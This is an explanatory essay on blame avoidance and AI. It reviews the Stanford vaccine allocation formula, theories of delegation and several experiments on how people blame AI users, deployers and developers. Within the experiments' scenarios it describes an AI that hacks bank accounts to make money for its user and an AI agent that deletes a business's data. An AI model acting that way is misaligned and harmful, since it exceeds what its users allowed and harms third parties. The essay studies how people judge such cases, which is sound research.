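# Would organisations favour AI systems that protect people from blame?

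## Blame, delegation and selection: the terms and the argument

Blame avoidance means choosing policies, procedures or delegates to escape blame rather than to get the best result. Political scientists have studied it in governments since the 1980s. More recently, philosophers, psychologists and economists have asked whether automated systems make it easier, since a person who acted on a machine's output can blame the machine when things go wrong. If organisations buy artificial intelligence (AI) systems partly for this protection, they could favour the ones that protect people best, whether or not those systems make the best decisions.

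### The Stanford vaccine formula

In December 2020 Stanford Medical Center drew up a list of staff to receive its first 5,000 doses of COVID-19 vaccine. The list included only seven of its more than 1,300 resident physicians, doctors in training who regularly treated COVID-19 patients, according to Michigan Public's *Stanford Apologizes After Vaccine Allocation Leaves Out Nearly All Medical Residents* (2020). The chief residents complained that the list included senior faculty who had worked from home since March. About 100 residents and fellows protested. BigDATAwire's *Algorithm Gets the Blame for COVID-19 Vaccine Snafu* (2020) quotes a manager telling them, "Our algorithm…clearly didn't work." The psychologist Minjoo Joo writes in *It's the AI's fault, not mine* that the leadership blamed the oversight on "very complex algorithms".

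The algorithm gave staff up to 3.48 points based on their age, their job and state public health guidelines, according to the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of AI failures. Residents scored low because they were mostly young and apparently had no assigned location in the hospital for the formula to count. Karen Hao, a journalist who had covered the story, told Marketplace in *Algorithms for vaccine distribution have a weakness* (2021) that the formula was a fairly simple set of rules turned into numbers. People had written every instruction, without machine learning, as Ross and Brodwin (2020) pointed out in *3 lessons learned from issues with Stanford's vaccine distribution algorithm*. The University of California's medical centre in San Francisco used a simpler method, giving priority to the employees who had most contact with patients, including janitors, according to GovTech's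 *Stanford Vaccine Algorithm Left Frontline Workers at Back of Line*.

So the case is barely about AI in the current sense. It is still a good place to start, because the managers' defence depended on having something other than a person to blame, not on how sophisticated the system was.

The defence did not last. In a letter of Thursday 17 December, the chief residents wrote that, as they understood it, leaders had identified the error two days earlier and had decided not to revise the list before releasing it. One neurology resident told reporters that people had made the algorithm and reviewed its results several times, so whoever approved the list was responsible. After the protest, the leaders sent staff an email saying "We take complete responsibility". The Stanford Daily's *Stanford Medicine tosses original algorithm, allocates more vaccines to front-line residents* reported that Stanford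 then let individual departments choose who went first, and that more than 600 residents and fellows soon had their vaccine. Pointing to the algorithm did little to calm the residents, but their anger doesn't show whether it helped the managers with their own superiors or their consciences.

### Four kinds of protection

Blame is a judgment, by others or by oneself, that a person or organisation is at fault for a bad outcome. Liability is a legal duty to pay or be punished for a harm, and it can fall on someone nobody blames. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart imagined a ship's captain who gets drunk and wrecks his ship. A court convicts the captain of criminal negligence, but his employer has to pay for the loss. "Blame protection" here means any reduction in blame or liability that a person expects or receives because an AI system took part in a decision.

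Protection from blame comes in four kinds, depending on who judges the person: their own conscience, the public, their superiors, or a court. Researchers do not always distinguish them. In *Hiding Behind Machines*, Feier, Gogoll and Uhl (2021) summarise their laboratory experiment as evidence that decision-makers can rid themselves of guilt more easily by delegating to machines than to people. But they measured how far other participants rewarded or punished the decision-maker, which is blame by others, and a person can escape that and still feel guilty.

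Suppose a bank employee refuses a loan because a model gave the applicant a low score. The bank's policy is to follow the score, so the employee's manager has no complaint. The applicant may still be furious with the bank, and if the model discriminated unlawfully, a court may make the bank pay even if every employee behaved correctly. The employee may feel relieved that the model decided, or uneasy about it. The model therefore gives firm protection from superiors, little or none from the public or the courts, and an uncertain amount from guilt.

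Conversely, a contract might oblige the developer (the company that built the model) to cover the damages that the deployer (the bank that uses it) has to pay, but do nothing for the bank's reputation. The public may care little about such distinctions, as Lufthansa found in 2017. Its fares jumped after its main domestic competitor went bankrupt, and the airline blamed its automated booking system. The outrage continued, and the head of Germany's cartel office replied that "companies can't hide behind algorithms", as Feier and colleagues recount.

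Anyone who claims that AI "reduces blame" therefore needs to specify who is judging and who is protected. It matters who is protected because the operator (the employee who works with the system) may want something quite different from what the deployer's lawyers want.

### Why people give up decisions they could keep

The theory of blame avoidance began as an account of elected politicians. In *The Politics of Blame Avoidance*, R. Kent Weaver (1986) argued that they mainly want to avoid blame for unpopular actions, and care less about claiming credit for popular ones. He traced this to a "negativity bias" among voters, who are more sensitive to real or potential losses than to gains. A politician who takes a benefit from one group and gives an equal one to another should therefore expect to lose support overall. In his account, politicians respond by keeping awkward choices off the agenda,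 finding scapegoats and passing the buck. They also give up discretion, even when keeping it would have let them claim credit.

This last point applies most directly to AI. Delegation means handing a decision to another person or a machine, rather than taking advice from them and deciding oneself. On Weaver's account, people may delegate a decision that they are entitled to make, and might make well, simply because keeping it exposes them to blame.

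Legislators used formulas to avoid blame long before they could use AI. In *Policy Leadership and the Blame Trap*, Weaver (2013) called one version "government by autopilot", in which lawmakers write a rule that automatically cuts benefits or raises taxes once some measure, such as a pension deficit, crosses a threshold. They want the change to happen, but with "clean hands", at a time when voters can no longer easily hold them to account for it. Several European countries have tied pensions to rising life expectancy in this way. These rules give politicians limited protection from blame because politicians can also change them, and both Swedish and German politicians softened automatic pension cuts in the run-up to elections. An AI system whose recommendations managers can override has the same weakness, because someone can always ask why they didn't override it.

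Political scientists disagree about how strongly negativity bias shows up in actual voting, and most people who use AI at work answer to a boss, not to voters. Some evidence suggests a similar asymmetry in how bosses judge the people who work for them. The Mandarin's *Politicians happy to blame public servants* reports research by Moynihan and Nielsen, who found that elected officials who saw performance data became more willing to hold public managers responsible for results, but only when the data suggested that performance was low. Managers in that position stand to lose more from a bad decision than they would gain from a good one. That gives them a reason to want protection from blame, though it does not show that they would look to AI for it.

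### Hood's three strategies, with AI in them

Christopher Hood's *The Blame Game* (2010) extended the analysis from politicians to public organisations at every level. Hood sorted blame avoidance into three strategies, and AI fits into each.

Presentational strategies are attempts to shape how people perceive an event. Officials spin the story, manage the press or avoid attention. Stanford's talk of very complex algorithms and Lufthansa's explanation of its fares are both examples.

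Agency strategies allocate formal responsibility by dividing up duties and jurisdictions. For example, an insurer might buy its claims assessments from an outside developer and name that developer in every refusal letter, so that angry customers can blame the developer instead.

Policy and operational strategies shape what the organisation does and how it does it, for example through strict protocols. A social services department might require its staff to follow a risk score and to justify any override in writing. A caseworker who followed the score can then truthfully say that they kept to procedure.

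The strategies differ in timing. A manager can improvise a presentational defence after the failure, using whatever system is in place. The insurer and the social services department have to arrange theirs beforehand, so they have a reason to prefer some systems over others when they buy one.

Deflecting blame in public may not work. In *Pass the Buck or the Buck Stops Here*, Miller and Reeves (2022) found in survey experiments that elected executives who accepted blame in a crisis kept more public support than those who deflected it, mainly because people saw them as better leaders. If the same holds for hospital managers, Stanford's leaders helped themselves more by apologising than by blaming their algorithm. The finding is less relevant to quiet protection from blame inside an organisation, where a superior asks only whether the employee followed the rules.

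Hood does not condemn all of this. A director who hands powers to an advisory board to deflect criticism may also improve the organisation. But this makes motives hard to establish. As Brendan Boerbaitz noted in a review of *The Blame Game*, people who create such structures will say much the same things about them whether their aim is to work better or to avoid blame. Motives are at least as hard to establish with AI. A hospital may sign the same contract and issue the same press release whether it buys a diagnostic system for its accuracy or to protect itself from blame.

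### Laundering and sinks

Two newer ideas describe what happens to responsibility when a system stands between a person and a decision. In *Agency Laundering and Information Technologies*, the philosophers Rubel, Castro and Pham illustrate one of them, agency laundering, with the example of a university department. The chair wants to abolish a subject without facing the anger of its specialists, so she hands the decision to a committee whose members she knows want the same thing. When the specialists complain, she says the committee decided.

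People launder their agency when they are morally responsible for something but give another person or process a causal role in it, present that person or process as neutral or reliable, and so obscure their own role and fail to account properly for what happened. An AI system can play the role that the committee played. Rubel and colleagues consider laundering a wrong in addition to any harm the decision does, because they think being responsible means owing other people an explanation. The chair knew the outcome in advance, but their definition does not require this, so it is easier to apply to a case like Stanford's, where the leaders said they had not anticipated the result.

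In *The Unaccountability Machine* (2024), the writer Dan Davies describes a more impersonal arrangement, the "accountability sink", which cuts the link between the people a decision affects and anyone with the power to change it. For example, a passenger whose flight is cancelled shouts at the gate attendant, who did not write the airline's policy and cannot waive it, and the complaint goes no further. Such an arrangement can arise without anyone planning it. One harm is that the organisation never hears the complaint and so cannot learn from it. Hao criticised Stanford on similar grounds, because no residents took part in designing the allocation, and once the formula was in use they had no channel for telling anyone that it was wrong.

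### What selection would require

If people want AI between themselves and a decision, their choices could also change AI itself through selection. Selection pressure is a consistent difference in how often variants are kept, bought or copied, which makes some traits more common over time. The idea comes from evolutionary biology. Selection requires variation, inheritance and differential success, but it does not require genes or anyone to intend the result.

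Variation means that AI products differ in how well they protect the people who use them from blame, and they plausibly do. One system might give a single firm recommendation, with a written rationale and a dated log that a manager can file. Another might list several options, state its uncertainty and leave the choice to the user, who may then decide better but be more exposed to blame. Explanations could also matter, since *The Conflict Between Explainable and Accountable Decision-Making Algorithms* (Lima, Grgić-Hlača and colleagues, 2022) suggests that a system that gives reasons for its decisions may come to look like an agent that deserves blame, and so draw attention away from its developers. If all products protected people equally well, blame avoidance could still push organisations from human judgment towards AI, but it would give no product an advantage over another.

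Inheritance means that a trait carries over from one generation to the next. For AI models, this depends on developers, who may reuse training data and user ratings from an earlier version, keep the same written specification of how the model should behave, or copy a feature that sold well for a competitor. If they started every release from nothing, strong sales of protective products in one year would not make the next year's products more protective.

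Differential success means that more protective products sell better, keep their customers longer or attract more imitators because of that protection. It can be hard to tell whether protection is the cause, since an accurate model also protects its users by making fewer things go wrong. If buyers want accuracy and get protection along with it, there is little reason to worry. The worrying case is one in which a slightly less accurate product wins the contract because it leaves a better paper trail.

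### The argument as a chain

Put together, the argument has five links:

1. When a decision goes wrong, the people involved receive less blame, or bear less liability, if an AI system took part in it.
2. People expect this.
3. Some of them choose to use AI, or to follow its recommendations, for that reason.
4. Organisations buy AI systems partly for the protection they offer.
5. Those purchases affect which behaviours developers keep, strengthen and copy.

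If all five links hold, AI models should become better at protecting people from blame than they would otherwise have been, and good judgment may suffer where it conflicts with that protection. If any link fails, the conclusion does not follow. The fourth would fail if employees badly wanted protection but a procurement office that never faces the blame chose on price. The fifth would fail if organisations bought for protection but developers trained their models mostly on other signals. If each link independently had an 80% chance of holding, all five would hold only about a third of the time. The links are probably not independent, so this calculation only illustrates why a plausible argument may still be unlikely to hold.

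The first link also has to hold predictably, because protection that comes as a surprise after an accident cannot have influenced the earlier decision to use AI. In the experiment by Feier and colleagues, delegators fared better after a failure if a machine had caused it than if a person had, but participants were not significantly more inclined to delegate to the machine. They did not seem to anticipate the advantage. Conversely, managers who wrongly expect an algorithm to shield them may buy one, and keep buying them until they learn otherwise from a failure as public as Stanford's.

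## Whether people are blamed less when an AI was involved

Most of the evidence on whether involving AI reduces blame comes from experiments in which people learn of a failure and say who is at fault. Some researchers find that people blame a decision-maker or company less when a machine was involved, while others find no difference or more blame. Much depends on what they compare the AI with. If people blame a judge less for following an algorithm than for deciding alone, the reason may be that following any advice reduces blame. To find out whether AI has an effect of its own, researchers also need to measure how much people blame a judge who followed a human adviser.

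### A delegated puzzle

Feier and colleagues ran their laboratory experiment in 2019 with 149 participants at a German university. Each participant tried to solve ten logic puzzles in five minutes, then chose whether their own answers or an agent's would count. The agent was another participant for 76 of them and an algorithm for the other 73. The researchers had programmed the algorithm to make mistakes as often as the people in the room. The computer then picked one of the ten puzzles at random, and a different participant received a bonus if the answer that counted was right.

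That other participant could raise or cut the chooser's pay by up to 40 units, worth €4. They didn't know whether the chooser had done the work or delegated it, or whether it had succeeded, so they entered an amount for each possible combination.

After a failure, participants in the machine group gave an average of 12.96 units to a chooser who had delegated and 8.53 to one who had done the work themselves. If delegation made no difference, a gap at least that large would arise by chance about 4% of the time (p = 0.041). In the human group the averages were 8.26 and 7.29, a gap that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.559). After a success, delegating made no significant difference in either group, so choosers did not detectably lose credit for using a machine that did well. Feier and colleagues concluded that choosers had shifted blame to the machine but could not shift it to another person.

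That conclusion is stronger than the evidence supports. A significant gap in one group and a non-significant gap in another do not show that the groups differ, because the two gaps may still be close in size. Feier and colleagues did not report a test that compares the gaps directly. The gaps were 4.43 and 0.97 units, a difference of 3.46 units, or about 35 cents. Working backwards from the published p-values gives that difference a standard error of roughly 2.7 units and a p-value of about 0.2, well above the usual threshold of 0.05.

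Only one of the four comparisons of this kind was significant, and by a small margin. The average payment was also positive in every case, so a chooser who failed typically received a smaller reward, not a fine. The experiment suggests that people forgive a delegator when a machine fails, but it is weak evidence that a machine protects the delegator better than a person would.

### The judge and the drunk driver

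*The Paradox of Algorithms and Blame on Public Decision-makers*, by Ozer, Waggoner and Kennedy, used far more participants and a decision closer to real life. Respondents read about a judge who gives probation to a repeat drunk driver. The driver then causes another drunk-driving accident and kills a pedestrian. In one version the judge decides alone. In the others the judge first receives a recommendation of probation or prison from an algorithm, an experienced probation officer or both, and follows or rejects the advice. Respondents rated how much blame each party deserved on a scale from 1 to 10.

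The researchers had registered a prediction that following the algorithm would reduce the judge's blame, but it did not in two American samples, of 923 and 1,842 people. Compared with a judge who decided alone, respondents gave about 9% of the scale more blame to a judge who followed the algorithm and about 6% more to one who rejected its advice. They also blamed the algorithm, but this did not reduce the judge's blame. A probation officer's advice had much the same effect as the algorithm's.

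These effects are small and did not change whether respondents would vote for the judge. In a second study with 1,423 people, the effects were in the same direction but not statistically significant. Following an algorithm may therefore increase blame for a judge, but the evidence is uncertain. There is much less evidence that it reduces blame, since none of the three samples showed a reduction.

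In the second study, Ozer and colleagues also looked for a reason. Respondents were more likely to say that the judge should have relied on their own judgment if the judge had followed the algorithm, and people who said this assigned more blame. In written comments they stressed that judges "hold the office". Ozer and colleagues estimate that this belief accounts for about two-thirds of the effect of following the algorithm, but they warn that the estimate is not very robust, and the effect itself was not significant in that sample. The explanation is still plausible, because the public expects judges to decide for themselves, and "the computer recommended it" can sound like an admission that they did not.

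Advice sometimes works as an excuse. In an experiment with real money, participants read advice from an AI, advice from a person, or no advice, and then made selfish or generous decisions (Leib, Köbis and Soraperra, 2025, *Does AI and Human Advice Mitigate Punishment for Selfish Behavior?*). Other participants, who could pay to punish them, punished selfish decisions less when the advice had encouraged selfishness than when there had been no advice, and more when it had encouraged generosity.

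Whether the advice came from an AI or a person made no difference to the financial punishment. However, evaluators held selfish people slightly more responsible if they had followed an AI's advice than if they had followed a person's.

The difference between the two experiments may come from the judge's professional duty to think independently. A participant in a money game has no such duty, so bad advice looks like an outside influence, which people commonly accept as a partial excuse. Many people who use AI at work are more like the judge. Leib and colleagues note that American lawyers have been fined between $1,000 and $15,000 for relying on AI-generated advice, so using AI did not excuse them from checking the advice.

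### Discrimination by companies and public bodies

Other experiments focus on the organisation instead of the individual. In *Algorithmic Discrimination Causes Less Moral Outrage than Human Discrimination*, Bigman, Wilson and colleagues report eight studies of sex discrimination in hiring. They based the scenario on a recruiting algorithm that Amazon developed and then scrapped, which had marked down CVs containing phrases such as "women's chess club captain". In the first study, participants read about either a human resources specialist or an algorithm that rated CVs from one to five stars and discriminated against women.

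In samples from the United States, Britain and the Norwegian technology industry, people were less outraged when an algorithm had discriminated than when a person had. They were also less likely to hold the company responsible or find it legally liable. Of the experiments discussed here, these most strongly support the idea that AI protects organisations. But companies also got less credit when an algorithm reduced inequality than when their employees did.

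Bigman and colleagues attribute the result to perceived motive. People are angry at discrimination partly because they take it as a sign of prejudice, and they doubt that an algorithm can be prejudiced. If so, using an algorithm should give less protection from blame when people have reason to suspect that the humans behind it are prejudiced. In one of the studies, participants were more outraged when the algorithm came from male programmers at a company known for sexist practices.

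However, people may not always see algorithms as free of prejudice. *People See Algorithms As More Sexist Than Humans*, a conference poster by Surdel, Bigman and Ferguson (2022), reports four studies in which 1,252 participants attributed more sexist motivation to an algorithm than to a human for the same discriminatory act. Bigman worked on both projects, so the conflicting findings do not come from rival groups of researchers. If people can see an algorithm as either more or less prejudiced than a human, a company cannot count on that perception to protect it from blame.

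Replacing officials with an algorithm does not seem to protect public bodies from blame. *Algorithmic discrimination in public service provision* (Alon-Barkat, Busuioc and colleagues, 2025) reports a preregistered survey experiment with 2,483 people in the Netherlands. Respondents held public organisations just as responsible for discrimination by an algorithm as for discrimination by humans. They held an organisation more responsible if it had developed the algorithm in-house than if an outside developer had built it, so buying the algorithm instead of building it gave some protection.

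It is hard to say why the two projects disagree about organisations. The projects studied different countries and sectors, and a citizen may expect more of a benefits office than of a private employer, but neither project varied country or sector within a single experiment. Bigman and colleagues measured responsibility as well as outrage, so the disagreement can't be explained simply by people feeling less angry while assigning the same responsibility.

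### The moral crumple zone

An algorithm might protect an organisation from blame while exposing the people who work for it. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls such a person a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In her comparison, a human operator absorbs the blame when a system they barely controlled fails, which protects the technology and the company behind it. Suppose a bank gives a loan officer two minutes to approve each of a model's decisions and doesn't show the officer the data behind them. If the model turns out to discriminate, the officer could be blamed because they signed every refusal.

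Some experimental evidence is consistent with this. *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams* (Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues, 2026) reports four studies with a total of 1,801 participants. Each uses a story in which a two-member team at a bank processes loan applications, and an audit finds that the team has made an error, such as discriminating against applicants or lending them more than they could repay. The story doesn't indicate which member was at fault. One member is human, and the other is either an AI system or another human. Participants divide responsibility between the two on a slider from 0 to 100.

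Participants assigned the human member 7 to 14 points more responsibility when the teammate was an AI than when it was a person. This held both when they imagined themselves in the team and when they judged someone else. In the fourth study, people who imagined themselves in the team took 56 points of responsibility when they worked with an AI and 45 when they worked with a colleague. When judging another employee, participants assigned that employee 64 points with an AI teammate and 55 with a human one. This is some evidence against the idea that an AI relieves people of guilt, although imagining responsibility for a loan error is very different from having caused one.

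Part of the reason seems to be that participants thought the AI had less freedom to choose its actions than a colleague would have. In the second study, this accounted for about 44% of the effect. Neither their views of the AI's mental abilities nor a sense that the AI threatened their own worth explained it. The studies were not preregistered.

The slider records how people divide responsibility but not how much of it there is, so the human's share can rise even if total blame falls. There was also no version in which an employee worked alone. In the first study, participants with an AI teammate took an average of 48 points themselves, leaving slightly more than half to the AI. An employee may end up with more of the blame after swapping a human colleague for an AI, but with less if they used to decide alone.

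A court cannot make an AI system pay, even if people put some of the blame on it. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*, asked 199 Americans to act as jurors and divide fault in two of four cases. In one, an editor gives an author's unpublished manuscript to an AI system and its contents leak. In another, an AI agent deletes a business's data. The jurors first divided the fault among the victim, the AI's user, the AI system and the company behind it. The researchers then told them that an AI system is not a legal person and cannot be at fault, and asked them to divide the fault again. The researchers call the company the "deployer", but in some of the cases jurors understood it to have trained the system too, so it plays part of the developer's role.

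Of the 190 jurors whose answers passed the researchers' checks, 69 (36%) gave the AI some fault in at least one case, as did 97 of the 389 individual verdicts. Nguyen and colleagues then used two benchmarks to examine where that fault went. One assumes that the company should take over the AI's whole share. The other divides the AI's share among the remaining parties in proportion to their existing shares, so if the AI had *a* percent, each of their shares is multiplied by 100/(100 − *a*).

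Three jurors in the manuscript case illustrate the difference. Each first assigned 10% of the fault to the victim, 40% to the company, 35% to the user and 15% to the AI. When the AI was removed, one juror moved its 15% to the company, raising the company's share to 55%. Another scaled up the remaining shares in proportion, to 12% for the victim, 47% for the company and 41% for the user. The third lowered the company's share to 30% and raised the victim's to 25% and the user's to 45%.

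Some of the AI's fault moved to the user or the victim in 71 of the 97 verdicts (73%), assuming the company should have taken all of it. If the AI's fault should instead be divided among the other parties in proportion to the fault they already had, the figure is 26 of 95 (27%). The first assumption is contestable, so the lower figure is better evidence that jurors favoured the company. Those 26 verdicts are about 7% of the total, because most jurors never blamed the AI. Some of the movement may also come from people changing their minds when asked the same question twice. Even so, the result is close to what Elish describes, except that the victim can also absorb the blame.

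Other jurors did the opposite. One explained that if a machine cannot be held accountable, "its creator should bear the burden".

### When the AI chooses the means

The AI systems in the loan and sentencing experiments mostly make recommendations or share a task. Carro and Lagnado (2026) studied more independent systems in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*. In their basic scenario, a user tells an AI to make money, and the AI does so by hacking into bank accounts. Participants rated how much blame each party deserved on separate scales from 0 to 100.

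When the user had ordered the hacking, participants gave the user about 87 points of blame and the AI 47. When the user had asked only for money and the AI had chosen to hack, they gave the user 50 and the AI 74. Much of the drop in the user's blame could be due to intent rather than the AI's autonomy, because the user intended a crime only in the first version. In a further version, the AI chose the goal as well as the means, and the user's blame stayed at about 49, so the additional autonomy gave the user no more protection.

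Participants blamed a user who had made an innocent request less when other parties were added to the story. In one study, Carro and Lagnado added a developer who had released the AI without testing whether it could attack banks. Participants blamed the user less than in the original version, even though the user had now also left the AI unsupervised. Their judgments of the AI hardly changed. In another study, the researchers described the AI as two components, a language model that planned the hacking and a tool that carried it out. The user's blame fell from 50 to 28. In both studies, the added parties reduced blame little or not at all for a user who had ordered the crime.

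Participants in these studies could blame everyone as much as they liked, so they could blame the developer more without blaming the user less. However, Carro and Lagnado did not include a version in which the user gave the same instructions to a human assistant. Their results therefore show what makes an AI better or worse at shielding the user from blame, but not whether an AI does this better than a person would.

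### Why the results differ

The experiments are easier to compare side by side.

| Experiment | What the researchers compared | How participants assigned blame | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feier and colleagues | Delegating to a machine or doing the task oneself | Changed the person's pay | Higher pay after a machine's failure |
| Ozer and colleagues | A judge who followed an algorithm or decided alone | Rated each party separately | Slightly more blame, or no difference |
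| Leib and colleagues | Following selfish advice from an AI or a person | Paid to punish | Same punishment, more responsibility with AI |
| Bigman and colleagues | Discrimination by an algorithm or a person | Rated outrage, responsibility and liability | Company judged less harshly |
| Alon-Barkat and colleagues | Discrimination by an algorithm or by officials | Answered survey questions on responsibility | No difference for the public body |
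| Nyilasy and colleagues | Working with an AI or a human colleague | Split 100 points between two teammates | Human's share 7 to 14 points higher |
| Nguyen and colleagues | Fault before and after ruling out the AI | Split 100% among all parties | Some of the AI's fault moved to user or victim |
| Carro and Lagnado | An AI that followed orders or chose the means | Rated each party separately | User blamed less when the AI chose |

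Part of the disagreement comes from how researchers measure blame. Joo, for example, tested in three studies whether people blame an AI more, and the humans involved less, if the AI seems to have a mind. When participants had to divide 100% of the responsibility, those who saw more of a mind in the AI gave it a larger share and the company a smaller one. When they rated each party separately, they still blamed an AI more if it had a name, an age and hobbies, but they did not blame the company or the programmers significantly less. The drop in the company's share in her last study was also statistically fragile (p = 0.045, one-sided test).

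When people must divide a fixed amount of blame, assigning more to one party leaves less for the others. Real blame often has no fixed total, since the public can be furious with a hospital, its director and its software supplier all at once. Separate ratings are therefore a better guide to public anger, and Ozer and colleagues, who used them, found that blaming the algorithm did not help the judge. Forced division is more realistic for legal liability, because a jury that divides damages does have a fixed total.

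Whether a person delegates to an AI or only takes its advice probably matters too. The delegators in the puzzle experiment handed over the whole task and fared slightly better, while the judge kept the final decision and did not. This fits the finding that respondents disliked a judge who seemed to abdicate a duty. But the two experiments also differ in another way, because no one has a duty to solve logic puzzles personally. A judge who handed sentencing over to an algorithm entirely might be blamed more rather than less. None of these researchers compared delegation with advice for the same decision.

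How autonomous the AI seems explains more. Nyilasy and colleagues found that people held the human responsible partly because they thought the AI had little freedom to act, and Carro and Lagnado found that people blamed the AI more when it chose the means itself. Both results suggest that people blame an AI more when it seems to decide for itself. It is less certain that they then blame the human less, because that depends on what the human meant to do. An employee who asks an AI agent for something harmless may get real protection from blame if the agent does something outrageous, but one who approves a loan model's recommendations probably gets much less.

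The severity of the harm does not seem to change how people divide the blame. In the second study by Nyilasy and colleagues, the human's share was about 65 points whether the team had falsified clients' finances or only misfiled their applications. Severity does affect the total amount of blame, however. In *Blaming Humans and Machines*, Lima, Grgić-Hlača and Cha (2023) ran three studies with 1,153 participants, who rated AI systems, their developers and their users separately. More harmful decisions mainly raised the blame on users, and less fair ones mainly raised the blame on developers. Neither had much effect on the blame on the AI. An AI might therefore protect people less after a serious accident, because they would get more blame while the AI would get no more than it would for a minor one.

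Lima and colleagues also tested whether explanations from the AI affect blame. Simple explanations did not change how much participants blamed the AI, its developers or its users. An explanation that revealed open discrimination, by race or sex for example, increased the blame on developers and users. This counts against the suggestion that a system that gives reasons will draw blame away from its developers and users, at least for the brief explanations in these studies.

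The least explored of these factors is who does the judging. Almost all participants were members of the public judging strangers, and their reactions varied. In the second study by Ozer and colleagues, the people who trusted experts most blamed a judge who had rejected the algorithm about 33% more than the people who trusted experts least did. None of these experiments asked managers to judge their own staff, although an employee may worry more about a manager's opinion than a stranger's. A manager who told staff to use the system may be more forgiving than the public, or may be the person most eager for someone else to take the blame.

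Finally, a supplier may protect people from blame better than the AI itself does. Dutch respondents judged a public body less harshly when it had not built its own algorithm, and participants in Carro and Lagnado's study judged a user less harshly once they heard about a careless developer. In both cases there was another organisation to blame. This would make AI less distinctive than it appears, because a company can also deflect blame by hiring an outside consultant. It also gives buyers a reason to prefer a well-known supplier over building their own system.

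### Who is protected

Operators are the least protected from blame when an AI is involved. People hold a human responsible for more of a joint error when the teammate is an AI than when it is a colleague, and jurors who must reduce an AI's share of the blame often shift some of it to the user. The main exception is an operator who made a reasonable request and could not have foreseen what the system would do. Even that protection may depend on people knowing of someone else to blame, such as a developer who skipped the safety tests.

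The evidence is mixed on whether organisations that deploy AI are blamed less. When an algorithm was responsible, private companies were treated more leniently for discriminatory hiring, but Dutch public bodies were not treated more leniently for discriminatory services. Deployers are more likely to be protected if they bought the system than if they built it, but this finding comes from a single survey in one country and should be replicated before anyone relies on it.

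People blame an AI's developers when they think about them. Participants in the studies by Lima and colleagues blamed developers heavily, and so did participants in the hacking experiment once the story mentioned them. A developer's best protection may be that few people know of it, since an angry bank customer usually knows the bank's name but not who trained its model. Developers and other companies behind an AI can also benefit when jurors shift the AI's share of the blame to a user or victim, though only a minority of verdicts showed this clearly.

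Executives are the hardest to assess, because none of these experiments includes one. The argument about organisations depends on whether the person who approved the purchase of an AI system is blamed less, and that person may be several steps away from any particular decision. The delegators in the puzzle experiment are the nearest equivalent, and their advantage was small and uncertain. The judge is a poor substitute, because judges decide each case personally.

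Together, the results suggest that a hospital director would gain little by telling the public that an algorithm had made a fatal mistake. The director might do better to buy the algorithm from an outside supplier and have a doctor approve each of its recommendations. If a patient died, the public could blame the supplier or the doctor. No one has tested whether this arrangement would satisfy the hospital's board, and the doctor would have good reason to object to it.

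## Whether people delegate to AI in order to avoid blame

An employee who lets an AI decide may escape some blame without having tried to. They may have used it to save time, or because their employer told them to. People delegate to AI to avoid blame only if they expect it to protect them and choose it partly for that reason. Experiments show that people delegate decisions to other people partly to avoid blame, but the evidence that they delegate to machines for this reason is much weaker.

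### Passing an unfair choice to someone else

In *Shifting the Blame*, Bartling and Fischbacher (2012) had groups of four students in Zurich divide 20 points, each worth about $2.40. Player A could choose a fair split of 5 points each, or an unfair one that gave 9 points each to A and player B and 1 point each to the other two. A could also pass the decision to B, who then had to choose between the same two splits. Afterwards one of the other two, chosen at random, could give up a point to deduct up to seven points from the rest of the group.

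When A chose the unfair split directly, the punishers took an average of 4.27 points from A. When A delegated and B chose it, they took only 1.31 points from A and 3.96 from B. They directed most of the punishment at B even though A had known that B might be unfair and could have prevented it.

Bartling and Fischbacher tested whether players delegated for this reason by running the same game with other students and no punishment. In this version, 17% of the A players delegated, compared with 56% when someone could punish them. Each version had only about 35 A players, but a gap this large would rarely arise by chance (p < 0.01). Since the two versions were otherwise the same, this is good evidence that people delegated to escape punishment.

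It is weaker evidence that they minded being blamed. After punishment was deducted, A earned an average of 5.93 points by delegating, 4.80 by choosing fairly and 4.73 by choosing unfairly, so a player who cared only about money would also have delegated. The two motives are similarly hard to separate at work, because a manager who is blamed may also lose a bonus or a job.

People also seem to learn to do this. When another group played ten rounds with changing partners, the share who delegated rose from 53% in the first five rounds to 66% in the last five. The punishers kept sparing delegators even after seeing the tactic repeatedly.

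Some companies openly sell this kind of protection. Bartling and Fischbacher quote the website of the McShane Group, a consultancy for firms in trouble. The group suggested that an interim executive could make the unpopular decisions and then leave, so that the permanent leaders could take over "untainted by any residual negative feelings".

### Delegating to a die

Unlike player B, a computer program gains nothing from an unfair split. In a version of the Zurich game that comes closer to delegating to a machine, player A could delegate only to a computerised die, which everyone knew had a 40% chance of choosing the unfair split. If it did, the punishers took 2.98 points from A, compared with 4.64 if A had chosen the unfair split directly. Delegating to the die therefore reduced the punishment by about a third, while delegating to a person had reduced it by more than two-thirds. Fewer players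 delegated to the die (39%) than to a person (56%), but this difference could be due to chance.

Bartling and Fischbacher propose a measure of responsibility that helps to explain the pattern, based on how much each player's action raised the probability of the unfair split. Suppose the probability rises from *p* to *q* when A delegates, then to 1 when B chooses the unfair split. A's share of the responsibility is (*q* − *p*)/(1 − *p*) and B's is (1 − *q*)/(1 − *p*). If *p* is 30% and *q* is 40%, A bears one-seventh of the responsibility and B six-sevenths.

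This measure assigns no responsibility to chance, so A keeps all of it if delegating to a die makes an unfair split more likely. The punishers were more lenient towards A than the measure implies. People may hold an AI more responsible than a die but less responsible than player B, depending on how far they think it makes its own decisions. This would fit the finding that people blame an AI more when it chooses the means itself.

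### Other reasons to use a go-between

People may also delegate to feel better about being selfish. *Self-Interest through Delegation* (Hamman, Loewenstein and Weber, 2010) reports three experiments in which participants repeatedly either decided how much money to share with a recipient or hired an agent to decide. Recipients received significantly less when agents decided, often close to nothing. Bartling and Fischbacher summarise the explanation by saying that the person who hires the agent feels less responsible, while the agent feels that they are only carrying out orders.

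However, some people who want to be selfish make the decision themselves instead of delegating it to an agent. In a similar game in *Self-selecting into being a dictator* (Ezquerra Guerra and Kujal, 2020), participants kept the decision for themselves nearly half the time. When they did, they gave recipients less than agents gave.

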